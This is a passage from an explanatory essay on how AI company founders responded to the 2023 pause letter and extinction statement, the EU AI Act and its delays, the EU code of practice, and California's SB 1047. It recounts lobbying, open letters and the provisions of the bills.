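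The few company heads in the study ran small firms. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who led the British research company Unstable Reality, did not believe any signer expected a six-month pause. He saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from journalists and regulators. He doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most tasks) would let researchers or ethicists get in their way.

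Perilli also said that he did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", though he had signed the letter calling for a pause. He wanted regulators to be able to examine the data and methods behind a new model, but feared rules so burdensome that nobody would bring one to market. He disliked the idea of people everywhere using an assistant in Microsoft Office that reflected the outlook of a few young men from elite universities. He also felt, for the first time in his years in the automation business, that the threat to jobs was real.

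James Koppel, the founder of a business that trains software engineers, was at the other extreme. He thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was enough reason not to build one. Arvind Tiwary, founder of Sangennovate, complained that engineers built the newest systems by "trial and error and no theory". Perilli and Koppel would vote differently on almost any AI bill, but their signatures don't show that disagreement. The pause would not have required any of the three founders to stop a training run.

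### Who signed the extinction statement

About 350 people had signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety released it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are near the top of the center's list, which also includes many of their co-founders: Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah of Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of his new company, Inflection AI. Torsten Reil, a founder of Helsing, a German company that develops AI for weapons and other military systems, also signed.

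| Founder | Company or role in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX, xAI | Yes | No |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Jonathan Cefalu | Preamble | Yes | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Investor, co-founder of Skype | Yes | Yes |
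| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | No | No |

Musk probably agreed with the extinction statement about the danger, even though he didn't sign it. He had described that danger in more lurid terms than most of the signers had, and two of his xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the statement.

Signing the statement did not limit what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could train or sell, or require them to agree on a remedy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would dilute the message. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme.

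That could be useful to founders who were already talking to governments. All three men had met President Biden and Vice-President Harris that month to discuss regulation.

Hassabis told Mallaby, in a passage that williamkiely quotes, that he "thought long and hard about signing that one" and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the view that AI carried no risk. He did not know how likely a catastrophe was or when it might come, only that the chance was not zero. Afterwards, he said, anyone who claimed there was nothing to debate would have to explain why he, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei thought otherwise.

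He recalled this years later for a biography, and it flatters him a little, but it fits what he did in 2023, when he rejected a measure he thought useless and endorsed a claim he thought true. However, someone who cared only about DeepMind's freedom to operate would have made the same choices.

### Altman's proposal to the Senate

Altman had proposed specific rules at a Senate hearing on 16 May, two weeks before the statement. The other witnesses, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, were IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had signed the pause letter. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules the witnesses would make, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal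 regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. He also proposed testing before release and, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, labelling and more international coordination. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* includes independent audits among his proposals.

The following week, Altman and two colleagues suggested an international body to oversee the most powerful systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman therefore already had a remedy in mind when he signed the extinction statement, and it was stricter than most of the laws legislators have passed since.

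Quartz called Altman's testimony "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation does well to welcome and help shape it. A licence requirement fits the definition of raising rivals' costs quite closely. OpenAI already had lawyers, safety staff and the attention of senators, and a newcomer would have needed all three before training its first large model. Altman told the senators that he did not want to burden small companies or open-source projects. A threshold based on capability would have exempted them at first, but they would have needed a licence just as they became serious competitors. However, a regulator that could revoke OpenAI's licence would have been a serious danger to the company, which then had little business apart from its largest models.

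Altman's later testimony is more informative. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Between the two hearings, a new administration had taken office and Chinese labs had become stronger competitors. He could have honestly changed his mind for those reasons, but his support for licensing also faded as OpenAI's business grew, as we would expect if the commercial explanation were right. Hassabis moved the other way, and by 2026 he was asking for a standards body for frontier labs inside the US government, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

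### Meta's absence

No leader of Meta signed the extinction statement, though a research scientist and a marketing director there did. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and he openly disagreed with them. In Hassabis's summary to Mallaby, LeCun believed that people would find a safe way to build AI and then build it that way. Hassabis objected that nobody yet knew a safe way, and that even if LeCun found one, he could not stop half the world from building AI the wrong way.

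Meta also had a business reason not to sign. It had begun giving researchers the parameters of its Llama models, and it released the next version for commercial use that July. If lawmakers came to see advanced AI as comparable to a nuclear weapon, they would probably question whether anyone should be able to download it. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, or from its partner Amazon had signed.

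Some supporters of open-weight models signed the extinction statement, although Mallaby writes that only they and Meta were missing from the list. Mostaque, who had made his name by releasing Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, signed both letters. Two members of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open language models, also signed the extinction statement. A founder's business model made signing more or less likely but did not determine it. Meta, though missing from the list, did accept some precautions. In July 2023 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising the White House that they would test models for safety before releasing them.

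### The objection that the warnings were marketing

Critics found it suspicious that companies were warning about the dangers of their own product. In March 2023 the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had argued that apocalyptic talk about AI's power served Altman's marketing strategy. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied the argument to an essay in which Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Customers who believe that a product is powerful enough to end civilisation may well believe that it can also do routine work, such as writing reports. An opinion piece in Undark made a similar argument about AI scientists, saying that the fear of extinction makes their work seem important.

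The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity might be connected with the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook had earlier asked for rules and so gained a say in how legislators wrote them. The center's main known funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money came largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He had also invested in Anthropic, and he signed the statement. This is a conflict of interest, although Open Philanthropy had funded research on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

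One reply is that the founders' warnings came before their products. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Hassabis met his future co-founder Legg at a lecture on AI safety. But even at that stage the founders needed investors and researchers, and a sense of enormous stakes helps attract both.

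The marketing explanation also doesn't easily account for the other signers. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and hundreds of professors had no AI product to sell. Comparing a product to a pandemic is also an unusual way to advertise it, and may worry customers such as banks. The sentence on AI's benefits that Hassabis wanted looks more like ordinary marketing than the text he signed.

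The critics have a stronger case when they say that the statement was convenient for the labs, because it made them look both powerful and responsible and required nothing of them. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing. But he also answered "They mean well. Most of them" when the magazine asked him for a comment as short as the statement.

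### The objection that they distracted from present harms

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, objected to both letters. The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the letter within days, in a response that DAIR published and repeated when the extinction statement came out. They argued that AI is already causing harm through what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker said it drew attention away from biased algorithms, stolen data, underpaid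 workers and AI's energy consumption.

Hendrycks answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks that society had to address while preparing for worse ones. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument in its FAQ, citing its support for laws against present harms, including the EU's AI Act.

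This is a fair answer to the claim that people must choose between the two subjects, since governments regulate both car exhaust and nuclear reactors. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion about founders in particular. In 2023, a rule on training data or on the pay of the workers who label it would have cost the labs money, and OpenAI was keeping the contents of GPT-4's training data secret. Warning about extinction cost them nothing that year, so a founder could sound responsible about the future without conceding anything in a current dispute.

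The objection applies more to the extinction statement than to the pause letter. The letter called for watermarks, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Several of the people the MIT students interviewed signed it mainly because of harms they could already see.

### Two letters in reply

On 18 July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for IT workers, published a letter meant to "counter 'A.I. doom'". Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, counted more than 1,370 signers, most of them in Britain, including founders, chief executives and academics. They declared that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. BCS had called the proposed pause unrealistic and thought it would help bad actors.

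The signers still wanted strong regulation, along with a code of conduct and international cooperation, and they thought Britain could lead by setting professional and technical standards. Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, so it too was recommending a remedy that would bring it business. Altman, who disagreed with Parmar about extinction, also asked for licences, but for the companies with the largest models.

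The venture capitalist Ron Conway and his firm SV Angel started another letter in March 2024. This time companies signed, including OpenAI, Salesforce, Hugging Face, Scale AI and dozens of other startups and technology firms (Davalos, 2024, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*). They compared AI to the printing press, electricity and the internet, and accepted a "collective responsibility" to maximise its benefits and mitigate its risks. The letter lists no specific actions. Altman said he was "excited for the spirit of this letter". The letter came out days after Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put profit ahead of humanity.

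SV Angel's letter puts the benefits of AI first, which is almost the reverse of the extinction statement's emphasis, yet OpenAI's chief executive endorsed both within ten months. The two are compatible, since a technology can be as useful as electricity and still be dangerous. Hugging Face, which had no signers on the extinction statement, also signed SV Angel's letter. Neither company had to change a product or a plan to sign it.

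## European founders and the EU AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating the AI Act in 2023, while founders were arguing over rules that no legislature had written. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The founders who lobbied on it mostly tried to narrow or postpone it.

### What the Act requires

The first draft focused on uses of AI, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to select staff, and few or none on most others. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the model for. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate language, images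 or video. Its maker must document how it built the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Commission presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The maker must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

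Makers of free open-source models are exempt from most of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a maker's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most founders who build products on rented models therefore have no duties under this part of the Act.

### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

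Altman spent the weeks after his Senate testimony touring capitals and calling for global regulation. Perrigo (2023) used Commission documents to reconstruct what OpenAI had wanted in Brussels, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published on 20 June 2023. Three OpenAI employees met officials there in June 2022, and that September the company sent a seven-page White Paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, though people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for a human's. It also wanted permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment, and lighter treatment for harmless uses in hiring and teaching, such as drafting a job description.

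OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought closely matched OpenAI's wishes. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to move the burden from the makers of general-purpose systems to the companies that apply them, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

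Altman's speeches contradict his company's lobbying less than they first seem to. OpenAI wrote the White Paper eight months before he asked senators to require licences, and his proposal would probably not have covered GPT-3. The company also told Perrigo that it supported Parliament's new category, with its own duties, for "foundation models" (large models that others build on).

Altman made a more awkward remark in May 2023, the same month as the Senate hearing, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused proposals to make them a legal minimum. The White Paper supports this complaint, because in it OpenAI described its precautions at length and appeared to suggest that they were reason enough not to treat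 its systems as high-risk.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

Ten days after Perrigo's article, European business leaders published an open letter opposing Parliament's version of the Act, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*. Its 163 signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Carrefour. Fifty-two are listed as founders or co-founders, but many of them had started companies outside AI, such as the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, the video-game publisher Ubisoft and the tunnelling-machine maker Herrenknecht. Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, were among the few who planned to train large language models. Yann LeCun of Meta also signed.

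The signers objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that the costs and liability would drive innovative companies abroad and investors away. They asked legislators to write only broad principles into law and leave the details to a body of EU experts, who would adapt them in dialogue with business.

In the English text, the signers did accept that a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release are "requirements that must be enforced". The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), has the same signers but weaker wording. It replaces the duty of care with transparency and describes the three items only as essential aspects that must of course be examined. A German executive may have agreed to less than an English reader would assume.

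Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, identifies three initiators of the letter: Airbus chairman René Obermann, investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. It also describes O as Mistral's main lobbyist and a shareholder. The list of signers gives only his former office, not his link to Mistral. As a minister in 2022, O said "we need more regulation".

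Parliament did not withdraw its rules for foundation models. It took them into negotiations with the member governments, where the founders found more sympathy.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha against rules for models

Mistral was about two months old when its founders signed the letter. The observatory counted 22 employees, yet the company soon had access to the French president and to the Commission's most senior digital official. Mensch and O both sat on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI. In Germany, Aleph Alpha, which also trained language models, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, joined the whole cabinet at its summer retreat. In lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should cover applications of AI, not models.

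Negotiations on the AI Act nearly collapsed on 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), pressure from national AI companies had suddenly turned France, Germany and Italy against regulating foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Euractiv (2023) then obtained a paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, which they called "mandatory self-regulation" (quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023). A critic writing for Verfassungsblog (2023) replied that this amounted to lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check.

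The final talks in December lasted 36 hours. The Act imposed binding duties on model makers, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposed, but the details were much more favorable to them. Legislators dropped many of Parliament's requirements, such as checks on fundamental rights, and reserved the heavier duties mostly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the observatory, GPT-4 was then the only system above that threshold. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" near the end of the negotiations. The threshold suited companies well behind the leaders, but Mensch wanted Mistral to catch up, and a model that matched the leaders' would probably exceed it.

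The observatory concludes that the two startups, together with the largest technology companies, captured the policy process. It has good evidence of their access to politicians but weaker evidence that this access decided the outcome, since the French and German governments had their own reasons for wanting a national AI champion.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a deal to distribute its models. Mistral had campaigned for European independence, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether it had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The tech journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the AI Act negotiations. The observatory cites no document that settles this. The investment was also small compared with the several hundred million euros Mistral had raised from others.

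### "Stop the clock"

By the summer of 2025, the EU AI Act's duties for model makers were weeks from taking effect, and the code of practice that would explain them was late. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. Within days Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, had drafted a letter in support and gathered close to 30 signers, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). They were mostly startup founders, executives and investors, including Anton Osika of Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language descriptions, and the investor Harry Stebbings. They asked the EU to pause the Act until companies had legal clarity, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

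A larger group followed on 3 July with the "Stop the Clock" letter, in which the EU AI Champions Initiative asked for a two-year delay to the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) counted more than 45 organisations that morning, and the initiative's page now shows 58 names. Mensch signed again, as did Robin Rombach of the image-model company Black Forest Labs and Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Most of the other signers ran companies that use AI or sell products built with it.

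Twenty of the 58 had also signed the June 2023 letter. Zu Fürstenberg, who helped start that letter, speaks for the initiative. General Catalyst, an American investment firm that had led a funding round in Mistral, runs the initiative.

The Commission refused to grant a general grace period, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the duties for model makers began on 2 August 2025 as planned. But in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Founders were only one source of pressure for that delay. Poland had suggested a pause and the Czech Republic had asked for at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zenner and Hallensleben, in *Don't abandon our values*, also mention direct requests from the US government.

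### The argument over regulating models

The founders' complaint about legal uncertainty was largely justified. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explained took effect, and the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a model maker came even later. In June, a founder planning to adapt a large model could not be sure whether the company would become a "provider" with a provider's duties. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French maker of e-commerce software, told Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90 percent of the Act. Its remaining problems included the definitions of "provider" and "deployer", the Act's term for a company that uses an AI system.

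Many founders also think the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. The employer knows when the model is ranking applicants, but the model's maker usually doesn't. If the law already has strict rules for hiring software, another duty on the maker may add expense without protecting any applicant.

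That expense is a bigger burden for a small company than for Google. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company Elfcare, told Sifted that the larger firms would "probably be fine" and that Europe would end up with less innovation and more concentration. If European companies stopped making models, hospitals and ministries would have to rent American ones on terms set in America. The signers of the June 2023 letter expected such models to shape Europe's culture as well as its economy. The worry about dependence has become more plausible since the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from customers in 2026.

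The Act's defenders reply that some faults can only be fixed in the model itself. A ten-person company that rents a model can't inspect its training data or remove its ability to explain how to make a poison. If the law exempted the maker, the company would be legally responsible for defects it couldn't see or repair. The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other researchers argued on similar grounds that general-purpose models carry serious risks and that the Act must not exempt them. The makers' duty to supply documentation helps founders who rent models, so their interests here differ from those of founders who train them.

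Regulating how employers, hospitals and others use AI also does little about the dangers in the extinction statement, because nobody would be using a model that had escaped human control. Torsten Reil of Helsing signed that statement in May 2023, and a month later Helsing's vice-president for AI signed the executives' letter. They may have disagreed, or they may have thought that AI was dangerous but that Parliament's draft was a poor remedy.

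On the delays, 43 organisations and nine individuals replied to the founders on 9 July 2025 in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They especially regretted that companies were citing missing technical standards, because they held industry mainly responsible for the hold-up. This is a reasonable answer to the large companies that help write standards, but not to a startup that had no seat on the committees. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible for technology, the signers used the argument about legal uncertainty to defend the Act. They thought the Commission itself would create uncertainty if it used a code to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed.

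The founders' prediction that capital would leave has not come true for Mistral, which raised a record funding round in September 2026, when the Act's model rules were in force. Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build large models in 2024, but Andrulis attributed this to the market, saying that a European language model was no longer enough of a business. Neither case shows how many companies would have started in Europe under a lighter law.

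### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is only for makers of models with systemic risk.

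Signing adds little burden for a company, because the Act applies to it either way. The European Commission offered signers less paperwork and more predictable supervision. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signers who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has since shrunk to 21 full signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the European companies Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Mistral, Mensch's company, signed less than a month after he had asked the Commission to postpone the duties the code covers. The two positions are consistent, since the code was probably the easiest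 way to comply once the Commission had refused the delay.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Early in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the proposed requirements "unworkable and technically unfeasible" (Quinn, *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*). When the final code came out, Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google's Kent Walker had also criticised the code, calling it a "step in the wrong direction", but Google signed. Meta's release of open-weight models doesn't explain the difference well, since Mistral releases them too and signed. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

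Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety, but that the copyright provisions were an overreach and other parts would harm innovation. It must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties by other means. Its choice fits a suspicion also raised in the dispute over the extinction statement, that founders prefer rules about future catastrophes to rules about training data. But the safety chapter is demanding for a frontier lab, and Musk was warning about AI risk before he founded xAI.

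### The delays of 2026 and the first enforcement

The Commission's November 2025 proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, reached its last round of negotiations in the spring. On 6 May 2026 the heads of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens called for a simpler AI Act in a joint article in several European newspapers. European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* summarised their argument that Europe was still debating regulation while the United States and China had moved on to using AI in robots and other physical systems. Mensch, the only founder among the seven, was still pressing for further changes even though a delay had already been proposed.

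Negotiators struck a provisional deal that month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Member governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the changes were in force by the end of July, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

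The signers of "Stop the Clock" asked for a 24-month delay on everything. They got 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for AI in products, and no comparable postponement for general-purpose models. The delay therefore helps industrial companies and healthcare startups more than it helps Mistral or Black Forest Labs in their main business. The Omnibus also added prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Signers of Amnesty International's *Open Letter* protested that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it had described and had not followed basic democratic procedures.

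On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Critics soon complained that enforcement was slow and understaffed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, answered the founders' old objection in a speech that autumn, arguing that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

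The first test of these powers came in October, over safety incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both are American companies that signed the code in full but had not signed the European letters against the Act.

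## California's safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

While European founders were fighting over the AI Act, the US Congress passed no comparable law, and the first serious American attempt came from California. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the bill mattered far beyond the state. Founders campaigned hard over it, and some of their most repeated claims were wrong.

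### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. That compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

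The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A harm didn't count if the model merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

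SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, and the conditions for a shutdown, and developers had to publish it with sensitive parts removed. Before release, the bill required them to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

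The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, on top of damages. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was and how it compared with other developers' protocols. Unlike the proposal Altman made to the US Senate in 2023, the bill did not require a licence.

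### A frontier lab and a small startup

A lab that paid $150 million for the computing power to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would have had all of these duties. A first violation that caused harm could have brought a fine of $15 million, and a later one $45 million. The damages after a catastrophe would have been far larger.

Suppose the lab publishes the model's weights, and an eight-person startup spends $50,000 adapting the model to review property leases. The startup would not have been a "developer" under the bill, so it would not have needed a protocol, an auditor or a shutdown procedure. To be covered, it would have had to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At the prices the lab paid, that would have cost $30 million, 600 times the startup's actual spending.

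The bill could still have affected the startup indirectly. The lab might have raised its prices to pay for compliance, or withheld the model's weights. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also warned that businesses could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the state had it shut down. A founder could reasonably oppose the bill for these reasons, but they were not the main ones in the campaign against it.

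### The campaign by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz

Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, published a letter against SB 1047 on 21 June 2024. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reports that more than 140 founders of AI startups signed it. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and was the voice of "Little Tech". With so little time to study a complicated bill, many signers probably relied on Y Combinator's account of it.

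The founders thought the law should punish people who abuse a model rather than its developers, who often can't predict how others will use it. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes their warning that liability for unintended misuse would discourage investment in AI research. They also feared that vague wording would let courts apply the bill to ordinary software, and that companies would leave California to avoid it.

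Wiener (2024) replied to both firms on 1 July. He argued that the bill didn't cover startups, because its obligations applied only to developers who had spent at least $100 million on training a model or used a massive amount of compute to adapt one. Companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving California, he wrote, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state. He said he had asked Y Combinator for suggestions in 2023 and was still waiting for a detailed proposal.

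Jaikumar Ramaswamy (2024), the chief legal officer of a16z, answered with a 14-page letter on 2 August. He wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, citing the many that had raised more than that from investors. The bill, however, counted only what a developer spent on computing power for one model. He also noted that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied to adapting a covered model. The developers had trained these three from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

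Cheaper chips would have reduced the number of models the bill covered, because it applied only to those that cost more than $100 million to train. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill. Ramaswamy was therefore wrong to predict that progress in computing would soon bring many startups under the law. They would have come under it only by spending much more, as some later did. He was right that the bill's definition of a developer does not mention doing business in California. A court would probably still have applied the law to companies offering their models there, but founders had a fair reason to want this in writing.

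He also argued that the bill created new liability, because contracts between software companies and their customers usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. This argument has limited relevance to the bill, because the victims of a biological attack would have physical injuries and most would have no contract with the developer.

a16z had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a large stake in the outcome. It and Y Combinator also presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to keep out newcomers. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it and many opposed it.

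### Could a founder have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". When the founders signed the letter, SB 1047 required developers to send a new state agency a certification "under penalty of perjury". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, quoted that clause and noted that perjury can carry up to four years in prison in California.

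Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an executive who made a wrong prediction in good faith would not have committed it. The founders' claim was false even for the version of the bill available to them at the time. But Wiener also overstated his case when he told Gardiner and Korte that it was "not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison". An executive who swore that a model had passed its tests, knowing that it had failed, could have been convicted.

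Ramaswamy made the more careful objection that executives would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody knows how to measure. He expected their lawyers to tell them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the documents useless to the state. This is a good reason to drop the perjury clause, and legislators did so in August. The final bill required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. Founders who spent little adapting existing models would not have had to sign a statement under either version of the bill.

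### Would the bill have banned open-weight models?

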